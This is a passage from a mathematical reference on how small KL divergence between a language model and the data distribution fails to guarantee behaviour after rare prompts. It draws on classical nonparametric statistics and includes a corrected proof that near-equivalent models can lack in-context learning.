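which is about λ when λ is small. If the nonsense overlaps with text that p sometimes produces, the KL is smaller still. A model that wrote nonsense in one document out of a hundred would be 0.010 nats from p per document. For documents of 1,024 tokens this is 0.00001 nats per token, several hundred times less than the variation between Sengupta's seeds.

Forward KL usually penalizes a model q only slightly for underestimating the probability of rare text. The penalty is infinite if q gives zero probability to something p produces, but a neural network's output layer does not normally give exact zeros. If p gives a text a probability of one in a billion and q lowers it to one in a trillion, this adds only about 6 × 10⁻⁹ nats to the KL. To add one nat, q would have to lower the probability to around e^(−1,000,000,000).

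For the reverse KL the two cases change places:

| Difference between q and p | Forward KL(p\|\|q) | Reverse KL(q\|\|p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of q's text is text that p never produces | 0.010 | infinite |
| q never produces text that makes up 1% of p's | infinite | 0.010 |
| After a prompt of probability 10⁻⁹, q gives a token 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The last row shows that reversing the KL does not solve the problem of rare prompts. The chain rule also holds for the reverse KL, with each prefix weighted by q(s), and here q produces the prompt as rarely as p does. The reverse KL would be much larger only if q also produced the prompt far more often than p. For a prompt that p never produces, such as abaa in the toy language, the reverse KL is infinite if q gives the prompt any probability, however well q completes it.

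Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, commonly uses the reverse direction. Trainers add a penalty for the KL from the fine-tuned model to the original, averaged over the fine-tuned model's own answers. The penalty is therefore high for text that the original would hardly ever have written, and low for text that the fine-tuned model has merely stopped writing. Since the trainers supply the prompts, each prompt is weighted by its share of their collection, not its frequency in natural text. A prompt that is rare in natural text can therefore have a large weight if the trainers include it.

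Amini and colleagues found a practical consequence of the asymmetry. A popular estimator of this penalty adds a correction based on the original model's probability divided by the fine-tuned model's. The correction averages zero in theory, but the fine-tuned model hardly ever generated negative film reviews, while the original often did, so the ratio was enormous in the few negative samples. The correction raised the estimator's standard deviation from 0.16 to 2.54, and the estimate was 6.28 nats instead of 6.76.

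Researchers have also proposed a measure that treats rare text differently, the coverage profile. It records how often q gives a text far less probability than p does.

### Epsilon as a number of samples

A KL of 10⁻⁴ nats is hard to picture, but it has a concrete meaning in terms of data. Suppose someone receives n independent sequences, all from p or all from q, and has to guess which. This person knows both distributions exactly and has unlimited computing power. If KL(p||q) = ε, the KL between the two possible collections of n sequences is nε, because each independent draw adds ε. By Pinsker's inequality, no event can be more than √(nε/2) more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, the best possible guess is right with probability at most

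1/2 + (1/2)·√(nε/2)

For nε = 0.01 this is 0.535, barely better than the 0.5 from guessing. So n draws cannot reliably distinguish p from q when nε is far below 1. With ε = 10⁻⁴, telling them apart reliably takes at least thousands of sequences.

Even this bound is loose for the prompt with a probability of one in a billion. The probability that a million sequences include the prompt is about 0.001, and otherwise the guesser learns nothing. The chance of a correct guess is therefore at most 0.5005.

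The same limit applies to training, since a learning algorithm has less information than the guesser. A trillion tokens make about a billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a training set of that size would contain the prompt about once. One occurrence is weak evidence about whether the next token has a probability of 0.9 or 0.5. The trained model's behaviour after the prompt will therefore depend mainly on its inductive bias, including how it generalises from similar prompts.

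A large nε, however, does not ensure that n draws are enough to tell p and q apart. If p produces a certain text once in a billion draws and q never does, KL(p||q) is infinite, but a million draws from p would have only about a one in a thousand chance of revealing the difference.

The difficulty disappears if a tester already knows the rare prompt and can supply it, because its probability then no longer matters. Each completion drawn from p then gives an average of 0.368 nats of evidence for p over q. With 20 completions, the tester can decide for p if at least 15 start with a. This rule is wrong about 1% of the time when the model is p and about 2% when it is q.

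### KL per token and KL per sequence

The ε in these bounds is a KL over whole sequences, and using a per-token figure instead makes the guarantees look much stronger than they are. Suppose a model's loss is 10⁻⁴ nats per token above the lowest possible value, on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Its KL from the data is then 0.10 nats per sequence. After a prompt that begins one sequence in a hundred, the bound on the local KL is 10 nats, so the model may do practically anything. Using the per-token figure would give a bound of 0.01 by mistake.

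If a model were above the minimum loss by only as much as Sengupta's runs vary between seeds, 0.0036 nats per token, its KL would be 3.7 nats per sequence. Reversing a preference of 0.9 to 0.1 at the first token of every sequence would use about half of that. A KL this small would therefore not guarantee that the model's predictions are close to correct on any individual prefix.

A per-token figure does support conclusions about situations that recur throughout a text. As before, the bound is a tolerance divided by a frequency, but the frequency is now the share of all token positions at which the situation arises. For example, if the text has just opened a quotation at 1% of positions, an excess loss of 0.0036 nats per token means that the local KL averages at most 0.36 nats over those positions. The tolerance and the frequency must both be per token or both be per sequence.

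For real text, even the size of ε is uncertain, because it depends on the unknown entropy of the data. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted two standard formulas for how loss falls with more parameters and data. With unlimited amounts of both, the remaining loss would be 1.42 nats per token under one formula and 1.03 under the other. The second formula predicted the losses of larger models better, but the gap between the two estimates gives an idea of the uncertainty. It adds up to about 1,600 nats over one of their 4,096-token sequences.

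### What next-token training guarantees on average

These bounds are weak for individual prefixes, but next-token training guarantees a good deal about a model's typical behaviour. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, ask whether a test that looks at several tokens together could reveal flaws in a model that predicts single tokens well. Their tests, called "distinguishers", are functions that read a prefix and the k tokens after it and return 1 or 0. For example, a distinguisher might return 1 if those k tokens contain an arithmetic error.

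To measure a distinguisher's advantage, cut a document from p at some position and let the model q write the next k tokens. The advantage is how much more often the distinguisher returns 1 for q's continuation than for the real one, averaged over documents and positions. For documents of n tokens, Cao and Vempala derive from Pinsker's inequality and the chain rule that

advantage ≤ √( k · KL(p||q) / (2n) )

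KL(p||q)/n is the model's excess loss per token. If this is 10⁻⁴ and k is 10, the advantage is at most 0.022, so any test of ten-token continuations will flag the model's text at most 2.2 percentage points more often than real text.

Their main theorem is more relevant to practice because it does not require the loss to be close to its lowest possible value. It concerns recurrent neural networks, which process a text one token at a time and carry information forward in an internal state. For any chosen advantage a, window k and distinguisher size d, minimising next-token loss at a suitable network size yields a model against which no distinguisher of size at most d, running within a set time, has an advantage above a. The model's size grows at most in proportion to k²(d + k)/a⁴ and does not depend on document length.

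The proof turns any successful distinguisher into a better model. Suppose a distinguisher has advantage a against q. The proof divides the text into blocks of k tokens, multiplies q's probability for each continuation the distinguisher flags by e^(−a), and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Cao and Vempala show that this lowers the loss by at least a²/(4k) per token and that a moderately larger network can compute the new probabilities. So if q has the lowest loss for its size, and the best model of the next size up lowers the loss by less than a²/(4k) per token, no such distinguisher exists.

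The trainer doesn't need to know of a distinguisher for this to work. The loss starts at no more than the logarithm of the vocabulary size and cannot fall below zero, so there is a limit to how many times it can drop by a²/(4k). Cao and Vempala pick the starting size at random from a range ten times as long as that limit, so trying two sizes is enough with probability at least 0.9.

The theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the true loss. It does not establish how much data this would take or whether gradient descent would find that minimum. The network may also take exponential time to run. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some kinds of text, such as large numbers followed by their prime factors, which are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find.

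The guarantee does not extend to rare prefixes, because advantage is an average over prefixes from p. A distinguisher that returns 1 only after certain prefixes cannot have an advantage greater than the share of positions at which they occur. A prompt that begins one document in a billion takes up one of the 1,024 positions in that document, so its share is about 10⁻¹². If q gives the next token after this prompt a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the best distinguisher for this difference has an advantage of 4 × 10⁻¹³. A model that satisfies the theorem for a = 0.01 can therefore complete the prompt in any way. A value of a small enough to prevent this would multiply the bound on the model's size by more than 10⁴¹.

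Averaging over positions weakens the guarantee even for common prompts. If every 1,024-token document began with the same prompt, a distinguisher that looked only at the token right after the prompt would have an advantage of at most 1/1,024, well below 0.01.

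## The mean of an unbounded quantity

The oldest known case concerns the mean of a single number, such as a firm's yearly profit. Let p be a distribution with mean zero, and form q by moving a fraction λ of its probability to one far value K:

q = (1 − λ) · p + λ · (all probability at K)

As with the model that occasionally writes nonsense, KL(p||q) is at most −ln(1 − λ), or about λ. The mean of q is λK. With λ = 10⁻⁶ and K = 10⁷, the KL is at most about a millionth of a nat, but the mean moves from 0 to 10. Raising K to 10¹² moves the mean to a million without changing the bound on the KL, because KL depends on how often a draw lands on the far value, not on how far away that value is.

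For the property "the mean is below 5", the threshold ε*(p) is zero at every p that has the property. For any ε > 0, we can choose λ small enough to stay within ε and then K large enough to push the mean above 5. Bertanha and Moreira give the mean as an example of this kind of failure.

No fixed sample size is large enough to rule out such a shift in the mean. Ten thousand draws from q miss K with probability 0.99, and a sample that misses K looks exactly like a sample from p. A billion draws would include K about a thousand times. But if λ = 10⁻¹¹ and K = 10¹², the mean still moves by 10, and a billion draws miss K with probability 0.99.

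### What Bahadur and Savage proved

*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) turns this observation into a theorem about tests. The theorem applies to any family of distributions that meets three conditions: every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member. The distributions with finite variance form such a family.

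Suppose a test of "the mean is zero" uses n independent draws and wrongly rejects with probability at most 5%, whichever mean-zero member of the family produced them. Then it also rejects with probability at most 5% under every member whose mean is not zero. A statistician could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting one time in twenty. The argument has four steps:

1. Take a member P with mean 10, and let β be the probability that the test rejects when the draws come from P.
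2. Mix P with another member H in the proportions 1 − λ and λ, choosing H so that the mixture has mean zero. For λ = 10⁻⁶, H needs a mean of −9,999,990.
3. With probability (1 − λ)ⁿ, all n draws from the mixture come from P. The test therefore rejects under the mixture with probability at least (1 − λ)ⁿ · β.
4. Since the mixture has mean zero, that probability is at most 0.05, and so β ≤ 0.05/(1 − λ)ⁿ. For n = 1,000 and λ = 10⁻⁶ the limit is 0.05005, and it approaches 0.05 as λ shrinks.

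*Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) states the corresponding result for confidence intervals. If a method yields a bounded interval with probability one under even a single distribution in the family, its coverage level is zero, meaning that some choice of distribution makes its probability of containing the true mean as small as one likes. This holds even when every distribution in the family has finite moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on).

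To see why, suppose the sample size is fixed and the interval is always bounded under a distribution P. Then there is a number W that the interval's upper end exceeds with probability below 0.01. We can mix a far value K into P with weight λ, choosing λ small enough that a sample includes K with probability below 0.01, and then K large enough that the mixture's mean exceeds W. The interval contains this new mean with probability below 0.02. Replacing 0.01 with smaller numbers brings the coverage as close to zero as we like.

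### Identifiable but not estimable

The mean is identifiable in the classical sense, and by the law of large numbers the sample average converges to it for any fixed distribution with a finite mean. Neither fact conflicts with the theorem, because the sample size needed depends on the distribution, and no single size is large enough for all of them.

If p has little spread, the first version of q (λ = 10⁻⁶, K = 10⁷) has a standard deviation of about 10,000, so it takes a hundred million draws to bring the standard error of the average down to 1. The second version (λ = 10⁻¹¹, K = 10¹²) takes ten trillion. Someone who has only the sample cannot tell which version of q produced it, or whether it came from p itself, in which case a few dozen draws would have been enough.

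By contrast, the median of a standard normal distribution p moves by only about 0.0000013 when we move a millionth of its probability to the far right, however far away K is.

### The modulus of continuity

Statisticians have a general measure of this kind of sensitivity. It usually relies on the Hellinger distance H, which, unlike KL, is symmetric and never infinite:

H(P, Q)² = ½ · Σ ( √P(x) − √Q(x) )²

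For any two distributions H² is at most half the KL, so a small KL implies a small Hellinger distance. The modulus of continuity of a quantity T over a family of distributions is

ω(r) = the least upper bound of |T(P) − T(Q)| over all P and Q in the family with H(P, Q) ≤ r

The modulus ω(r) is the largest change in T for a given distance r, so if ω(r) shrinks to zero with r, nearly equal distributions have nearly equal values of T. Conversely, the threshold ε* is the smallest distance that allows a given change in T, such as a mean rising from 0 to 5.

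Donoho and Liu (1991), in *Geometrizing Rates of Convergence, II*, showed that the modulus also determines how accurately T can be estimated. They considered families that contain all mixtures of their members. They also required T to be linear, as the mean is, so that its value for a mixture is the weighted average of the values for its parts. The best achievable worst-case error with n draws is then ω(1/√n), up to constant factors. The radius is 1/√n because n draws cannot reliably separate distributions much closer than that.

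The modulus ω(r) is infinite at every r above zero for the mean of an unbounded quantity. For the probability of a single event, it is at most √2 · r. With 10,000 draws, r is 0.01 and this bound is 0.014.

Narrowing the theorem's guarantee from the whole family to distributions that the data cannot exclude does not remove the problem. Graham and Rotnitzky (2026), in *On Local Inference for Functionals of Ill-Posed Inverse Problems*, set out a standard result for intervals that must be valid only for distributions very near a fixed distribution P₀. If the quantity is unbounded in every such neighbourhood, the expected length of the interval is infinite at every sample size. For example, with 1,000 draws, a 95% interval that is valid within a Hellinger distance of 0.0022 of P₀ must be infinitely long with probability at least 0.8 when P₀ is the true distribution.

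### Restricting the family

The standard reply to Bahadur and Savage is that we often know more than the theorem assumes. Exam marks lie between 0 and 100, so nobody needs to worry about a mark of ten million. If every value lies between −K and K, the means of two distributions differ by at most 2K times their total variation distance, and Pinsker's inequality then gives

|mean of p − mean of q| ≤ 2K · √(ε/2)

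when KL(p||q) ≤ ε. The table applies this with ε = 10⁻⁶. Its last column uses an interval due to Anderson, which, as Romano and Wolf explain, extends at most about 1.36/√n times the width of the range on either side of the sample average.

| Bound K on the size of any value | Shift from moving a millionth of the probability to K | Largest shift within 10⁻⁶ nats | Margin of a valid 95% interval, 10,000 draws |
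|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.14 | ±2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 14 | ±272 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 14,000 | ±272,000 |

With a bound of 100, moving the mean by 10 in this way would require a λ of 0.1. The KL could then be as large as 0.105 nats, a hundred thousand times more than before, and a few dozen draws would normally include the far value. The third column is larger than the second because p may already have half its probability at each end of the range. Moving 0.07% of the total probability from one end to the other then gives a KL of only a millionth of a nat.

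The bound must be the same for every distribution in the family, and the statistician must know it in advance. A finite range for each distribution is not enough, because q has a finite range whenever p does. A bound on the variance must meet the same conditions. If no standard deviation in the family exceeds 100, a λ of 10⁻⁶ allows a K of at most about 100,000, and the mean shifts by at most about 0.1. But as *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) notes, no finite-length interval is available when the variance is unknown.

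If a quantity is bounded on only one side, its mean can be tested in only one direction. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests that assume only that the values are never negative. A non-negative random variable with a mean of at most 1 exceeds 100 at most 1% of the time, so a single draw above 100 is good evidence that the mean is greater than 1. No sample is enough to establish that the mean is small, since a rare, very large value remains possible.

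A known range helps only if the method uses it. Romano (2004), in *On Non‐parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t‐test, and Related Problems*, points out that for most non-parametric families the worst-case false-rejection rate of the t-test, the textbook test for a mean, is 100% at every sample size. The problem arises even when the distribution is confined to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose a variable equals 0.00001 with probability 0.99999 and −0.99999 otherwise, so its mean is exactly zero. A thousand draws will all equal 0.00001 with probability 0.99. The sample then has no spread, so the estimated standard error is zero and the t-test rejects the true mean.

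Valid methods can still be nearly as precise as approximate ones. Romano and Wolf constructed an interval for the mean of values between 0 and 1 that is valid at every sample size and, in large samples, as narrow as the usual normal-approximation interval. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) shows that another method, the Gaffke interval, is also this narrow in large samples.

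### Near observational equivalence

Econometricians had a similar difficulty in determining whether recessions lower output permanently. The effect of a shock fades in a stationary process, but part of it is permanent in a process with a unit root, such as a random walk. Faust (1993), in *Near Observational Equivalence and Unit Root Processes*, defined a notion of near observational equivalence for such cases. Blough (1994), in *Near Observational Equivalence and Persistence in GNP*, explains it to mean that processes in one class can match any behaviour of a process in the other as closely as we like over any finite sample.

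Blough's example adds a random walk with very small steps to white noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the steps have a standard deviation of 0.001. After 200 periods the walk has typically drifted by only 0.014, and the KL divergence from pure noise to the sum is about 0.00007 nats for the whole record, even though only the sum has a unit root. The walk would eventually become detectable in a longer record, but for any fixed length, a small enough step size makes it practically undetectable.

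The consequences resemble those for the mean. Faust showed that, without further restrictions, the worst-case false-rejection rate of any consistent unit root test rises to one as the sample grows. Bayesian methods have a similar problem, because for any prior there are others that make the same predictions about everything observable but lead to arbitrarily different conclusions about unit roots.

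Blough also fitted both kinds of model to American output per head from 1948 to 1994. In the stationary model, the effect of a shock eventually disappears, while in the unit root model, a shock permanently changes output by 1.6 times its initial size. A wider model that included both gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 1.98 for the permanent effect. Blough concluded about unit roots that "we cannot know and we should not care", because a unit root by itself implies nothing about any finite horizon. This argument does not apply to a rare prompt, because a user can type one at any time.

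Much of the 2024 definition already appears in this work, which concerns a yes-or-no property and near-copies that lack it. But near observational equivalence is a much stronger condition, because every process in either class must have such near-copies at every degree of closeness. The 2024 definition requires only one near-copy of a given p at a stated tolerance, so it can also describe a property that is safe at one tolerance and unsafe at another.

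Faust (1996), in *Theoretical Confidence Level Problems with Confidence Intervals for the Spectrum*, applied the argument to the spectrum of a time series, which shows how much of its variation comes from cycles of each frequency. A very high but very narrow peak adds almost nothing to the total variation, much as a tiny λ at a huge K adds almost nothing to the KL. The textbook confidence intervals for the height of the spectrum at one frequency therefore have a coverage level of zero. Faust suggests either restricting the family of processes or estimating the average height over a band of frequencies instead. For the mean, the counterpart of the second remedy is to cap every value before averaging. Faust warns that both remedies require a choice, either of how many parameters to allow or of how wide to make the band, and that applied work seldom states it. If the choice is poor, the true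 confidence level in a given sample can still be close to zero.

### Identification from rare observations

In the cases so far, a rare event changes the answer because its value is extreme. Khan and Tamer (2010), in *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation*, study quantities that are identifiable only through very rare observations. One example is the average effect of a treatment when some people are very unlikely to receive it.

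Suppose doctors give a drug to half of their younger patients but to only one in 10,000 of the oldest. A common method weights each treated patient by one over the probability of treatment, so a single treated patient in the oldest group stands for 10,000 people. The average effect is identifiable as long as every patient has some chance of treatment. But if those chances can be arbitrarily close to zero, the weights are unbounded, and Khan and Tamer show that estimates can converge more slowly than the usual 1/√n rate.

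This is the older result closest to the problem of rare prompts. By the chain rule, a change in how the oldest patients respond to the drug adds to the KL only in proportion to how often such patients receive it, just as a change after a rare prefix does. But Khan and Tamer ask how fast the error in an estimate shrinks as the sample grows, while Reizinger and colleagues ask whether a model at a fixed distance from the data shares a property with the data.

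The problem is also milder than that of the unbounded mean. Graham and Rotnitzky list it among the problems where valid inference is possible near a given distribution, even though no useful guarantee covers the whole family. Their list also includes a ratio of two means whose denominator may be arbitrarily close to zero. A next-token probability is such a ratio, with the probability of the prefix as its denominator. The numerator and denominator are each the mean of a quantity that is either 0 or 1, so a small KL divergence keeps both nearly fixed. The sensitivity comes from the division, and a lower limit on the prefix's probability removes it, just as an upper limit on K does for the mean.

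## In-context learning in a mixture of hidden Markov models

If a prefix's probability has a lower limit, a small KL divergence also limits how much two models can differ after that prefix. Prompts made of examples have no such limit, because each added example makes the prompt less probable. Yet language models can infer a task from the examples in a prompt and carry it out without further training, an ability known as in-context learning. Reizinger and colleagues use it as their main example of ε-non-identifiability. They start from a theory in which a model that equals the data distribution learns in context, and construct a nearly equivalent model that does not.

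### How examples can reveal a task

The theory comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Its opening example is a three-line prompt for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The lines are "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". OpenAI had not trained it specifically to learn from examples, and ordinary text seldom looks like this prompt. A biography usually moves from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, but the prompt goes from "German" to another name.

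Xie and colleagues model text with hidden Markov models. Such a model moves through a series of hidden states, for example "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and emits one token from each. The next state depends only on the current one, through a table of transition probabilities. Each table is a "concept", written θ. To produce a document, one draws a concept from a fixed distribution, the prior, and then runs the hidden Markov model with that concept. The data distribution p is therefore a mixture:

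p(document) = Σ_θ p(θ) · p(document | θ)

A prompt consists of n examples and a test input. Each example has k tokens, the last of which is the answer, and is followed by a delimiter such as a line break. All the examples come from the same concept, θ*, but none continues from the one before, so the transitions between them look unnatural. The test input is one more example without its answer.

A model that equals p completes the prompt by averaging the concepts' predictions, weighting each concept by its probability given the prompt. Suppose there are two concepts with equal prior probability, one in which a nationality follows the name and one in which an occupation does. Suppose also that each example is ten times as probable under the nationality concept, but each jump to the next example may be up to twice as probable under the occupation concept. After n examples, the odds in favour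 of the nationality concept are at least 5ⁿ to 1, or 25 to 1 after two examples and 3,125 to 1 after five. The model's prediction for Marie Curie then comes almost entirely from the nationality concept. If jumps could be up to 20 times as probable under the occupation concept, more examples might not raise these odds.

The theorem makes this comparison precise. It requires that, for every wrong concept θ,

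Σ_j KL_j(θ*||θ) > e_start + e_delim

The left side is the average KL between the next-token distributions under θ* and under θ, summed over the k tokens of an example. This sum is the evidence that one example provides. The right side allows for the unnatural jumps. e_start is the log of one over the smallest probability with which θ* begins a document in any hidden state, and e_delim depends on how differently the concepts produce delimiters. If the condition holds, along with some regularity assumptions, then as n grows, the most probable answer under p becomes the one that is most probable under θ*.

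Longer examples provide more evidence, so they make the condition easier to meet. A wrong concept that fails the condition must be close to θ* in KL, so it makes similar predictions. Xie and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that the extra error in this case falls roughly in proportion to 1/k. They also tested longer examples with GPT-3 on predicting the last word of a passage. Accuracy was 69.8% with five examples about as long as the test passages and 70.7% with five longer ones. Repeating the short examples to make the prompt longer gave 69.6%. The differences agree with the theory but are too small to be strong evidence for it.

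A better test used about ten million tokens of artificial text from five equally probable concepts. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older recurrent type, both learned in context when trained on this text. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Transformers trained on text from a single concept or on text with random transitions did not learn in context. Models trained on the five concepts also failed on prompts from concepts that were not in the training text. In this setting, in-context learning depends on the mixture, as the theory predicts.

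The theorem assumes that the model equals p exactly. The trained networks only approximated p, so the theorem does not explain why they succeeded.

### Proposition 3.1 and its proof

Reizinger and colleagues show that an approximation can fail, however close it is. Let n₀ be the number of examples beyond which p's top answer is right. Proposition 3.1 states that for every ε > 0 there is a number n₁ ≥ n₀ such that, for every n ≥ n₁, some distribution q_n has two features:

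- KL(p||q_n) ≤ ε, measured over texts as long as the prompt.
- After a prompt with n examples, the top answer under q_n is wrong.

The proof constructs q_n in four steps.

1. **Keep p almost everywhere.** After most prefixes, q_n has the same next-token distribution as p. The exceptions are prefixes in the shape of a prompt with n examples, with a delimiter after every k tokens and a test input at the end.

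2. **Swap the top two answers.** After such a prefix, let a₁ be the probability of the top answer under p and a₂ that of the runner-up. Under q_n the top answer gets (a₁ + a₂)/2 − δ/2 and the runner-up gets (a₁ + a₂)/2 + δ/2, where δ is a small positive number. If p gives "Polish" 0.6 and "French" 0.3, and δ is 0.02, then q_n gives "Polish" 0.44 and "French" 0.46. All other answers keep their probabilities.

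3. **Bound the KL.** By the chain rule, only the altered prefixes contribute. KL(p||q_n) is therefore at most a constant C times the probability that p produces prompt-shaped text with n examples, where C is an upper limit on the local KL.

4. **Show that prompt-shaped text becomes rare.** Such text needs a delimiter at n fixed positions. If the chance of a delimiter at each of them is at most c, whatever came before, then the probability of the whole pattern is at most cⁿ.

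The result is

KL(p||q_n) ≤ C · cⁿ

Suppose c = 0.5 and C = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. With 20 examples the bound is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ nats, and with 30 it is 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. For a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁴, 14 examples are enough if p itself answers correctly by then. In the example with "Polish" and "French", the local KL is only 0.058 nats, so the actual KL divergence can be much lower than the bound.

### Repairs to the proof

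The proof has gaps in steps 2 to 4. The corrections below are this reference's own.

#### The size of the swap

Reizinger and colleagues take C to be ln(2/(1 − δ)). That requires

2a₁/(a₁ + a₂ − δ) ≤ 2/(1 − δ)

The two sides are equal when a₁ = 1, but the inequality can fail when a₁ is smaller. With a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 0 and δ = 0.1, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 2.22. Those values leave half the probability unassigned, so they are not a valid distribution over a finite vocabulary. But the inequality still fails if fifty other tokens share the missing half equally, in which case a₂ is 0.01 and the left side is 2.44.

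A small enough δ would restore the inequality for any given vocabulary. But the proof ends by setting δ to the smaller of a₁ + a₂ and a quantity that approaches 1 as n grows. If a₁ + a₂ is below 1, δ equals a₁ + a₂ once n is large enough. The former top answer then has zero probability under q_n, so the KL divergence is infinite.

Both problems disappear if δ is at most half of a₁. Then a₁ + a₂ − δ is at least a₁/2, so the left side is at most 4. The runner-up gains probability, so its term in the local KL is zero or negative. The constant C = ln 4 therefore works for every prompt and every vocabulary.

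#### Several delimiter states

Step 4 relies on an assumption from Xie and colleagues that, under every concept except θ*, the chance of moving to any particular delimiter state is below some number c₂. Reizinger and colleagues add that c₂ is less than 1 and conclude that prompt-shaped text has a probability of at most c₂ⁿ. But the proof needs a bound on the total chance of moving to a delimiter state, which may exceed c₂ because several hidden states may emit the delimiter.

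Suppose that under some concept the text always passes through k ordinary states, moves to one of two delimiter states with probability 0.5 each, and then starts again. Each delimiter state has a probability of 0.5, so c₂ = 0.6 satisfies the assumption, even though a delimiter follows every k tokens. If documents under this concept usually begin at the first ordinary state, most of them are prompt-shaped at every length, so the bound of 0.6ⁿ is false.

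Defining c as an upper bound on the total probability of all delimiter states fixes this. With d such states, c = d · c₂ works if it is below 1. The artificial data of Xie and colleagues have ten delimiter states, so c₂ would have to be below 0.1. Those data satisfy the corrected condition even if c₂ is larger. Each concept gives every transition a positive probability, so the chain can always move to an ordinary state. Since there are only five concepts, some c below 1 works for all of them.

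#### The weight of the true concept

The assumption about c₂ does not cover θ* itself. Reizinger and colleagues leave θ* out of the calculation, arguing that a single point has measure zero. That is true if the prior is spread continuously over the concepts, but not if θ* has positive prior weight. In the artificial data, each of the five concepts has a prior weight of 0.2. The omission also conflicts with the theorem that the proposition builds on, whose proof divides by the prior weight of θ*.

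Xie and colleagues also assume that every transition under θ* has a probability above some positive number c₅. From any state, the chain therefore moves to an ordinary state with a probability above c₅, so the chance of a delimiter is below 1 − c₅. Prompt-shaped text thus becomes exponentially rare under θ* too, and c can be the larger of the two limits.

The decline may be much slower than in the example with c = 0.5. With 90 ordinary states, as in the artificial data, and an illustrative c₅ of 0.001, the limit for θ* is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. It then takes about 100 examples to bring the bound below 10⁻⁴.

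#### Prompts that p answers wrongly

Some text in the shape of a prompt is nonsense, and p may answer it wrongly however many examples it contains. Swapping the top two answers could then make q_n right where p was wrong. To avoid this, we can alter q_n only after the prompts that p answers correctly. The KL can only fall as a result, and the top answer under q_n is then wrong after every prompt with n examples. (The paper also prints a sum where the chain rule needs a product, but its later steps use the product.)

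With these changes the proposition holds whenever c is below 1.

### One model that fails at every length

The proposition provides a different q_n for each n, and each q_n fails at only one prompt length. Reizinger and colleagues define an in-context learner as a model whose top answer becomes right as the number of examples goes to infinity. If we extend q_n to longer texts by copying p, it answers correctly again once the prompt has more than n examples, so it is still an in-context learner by that definition.

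A single model that fails at every length from n₁ on costs only slightly more. This extension is also this reference's own. Let q equal p except after prompts with n₁ or more examples, where it swaps the top two answers as before. The chain rule adds up the contributions from all the lengths:

KL(p||q) ≤ C · (c^n₁ + c^(n₁+1) + c^(n₁+2) + …) = C · c^n₁ / (1 − c)

With c = 0.5, the sum is twice its first term. A model that is wrong at every length of 20 or more examples is at most 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ nats from p, and 15 examples, instead of 14, are enough for a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The bound applies to documents of any length because the series converges.

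This q lacks the limit property, and a large enough n₁ brings it within any ε of p. The threshold ε*(p) for being an in-context learner in the limit is therefore zero. In this respect the property is like having a unit root, which one cannot establish from a record of fixed length.

By contrast, a property such as "answers correctly after 20 examples" has a positive threshold if p clearly prefers the right answer after every prompt with 20 examples. This is because there are finitely many such prompts, and each has a positive probability under Xie and colleagues' assumptions. The threshold is tiny, at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ nats if c = 0.5, but a model closer to p than the threshold must answer all of these prompts correctly. Users supply only a finite number of examples, so these thresholds matter more in practice than the limit does.

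### What the result implies for trained models

The proposition proves that some models close to p in KL divergence fail to learn in context, but it does not show that training would find one. To behave like q, a network would have to use the examples correctly in shorter prompts, then rank the runner-up first once the prompt reached n₁ examples. Nothing in the training data favors this switch. Reizinger and colleagues therefore attribute the in-context learning of trained models to inductive bias.

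The two answers may swap ranks by only a small margin. In the example, "Polish" falls from 0.6 to 0.44. A user who always takes the top answer gets "French" every time, but a user who samples answers still gets "Polish" 44% of the time. This swap is enough for the proof, because Xie and colleagues judge a model by its top answer. A much larger change would also add very little to the overall KL divergence. Suppose p gives the right answer probability 0.9 and the runner-up 0.1, and q gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The local KL is then 3.8 nats. With c = 0.5 and 30 examples, the change adds at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ nats to the overall KL, and even answers sampled from q are almost always wrong.

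Xie and colleagues' experiments show how much in-context learning can vary between trained models with similar loss. The table gives their results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each.

| Network | Validation loss per token | In-context accuracy, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% ± 5.7 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% ± 7.1 |
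| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% ± 3.4 |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% ± 1.1 |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that the 16-layer transformer did better than the 12-layer one at the same loss. But the intervals overlap, and with a vocabulary of 150 tokens the 16-layer model did worse, at 98.1% against 98.4%. The LSTM is a more convincing case, since its accuracy was clearly higher than that of both transformers even though its loss was slightly higher.

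Even so, these models are not near-equivalent in the sense of the proposition. The validation documents have 1,024 tokens, so a difference of 0.02 nats per token is about 20 nats per document. Even two losses that both round to 1.33 may differ by up to about 10 nats per document. The table shows that loss predicts in-context accuracy poorly at this scale, but the models may also differ on common prompts.

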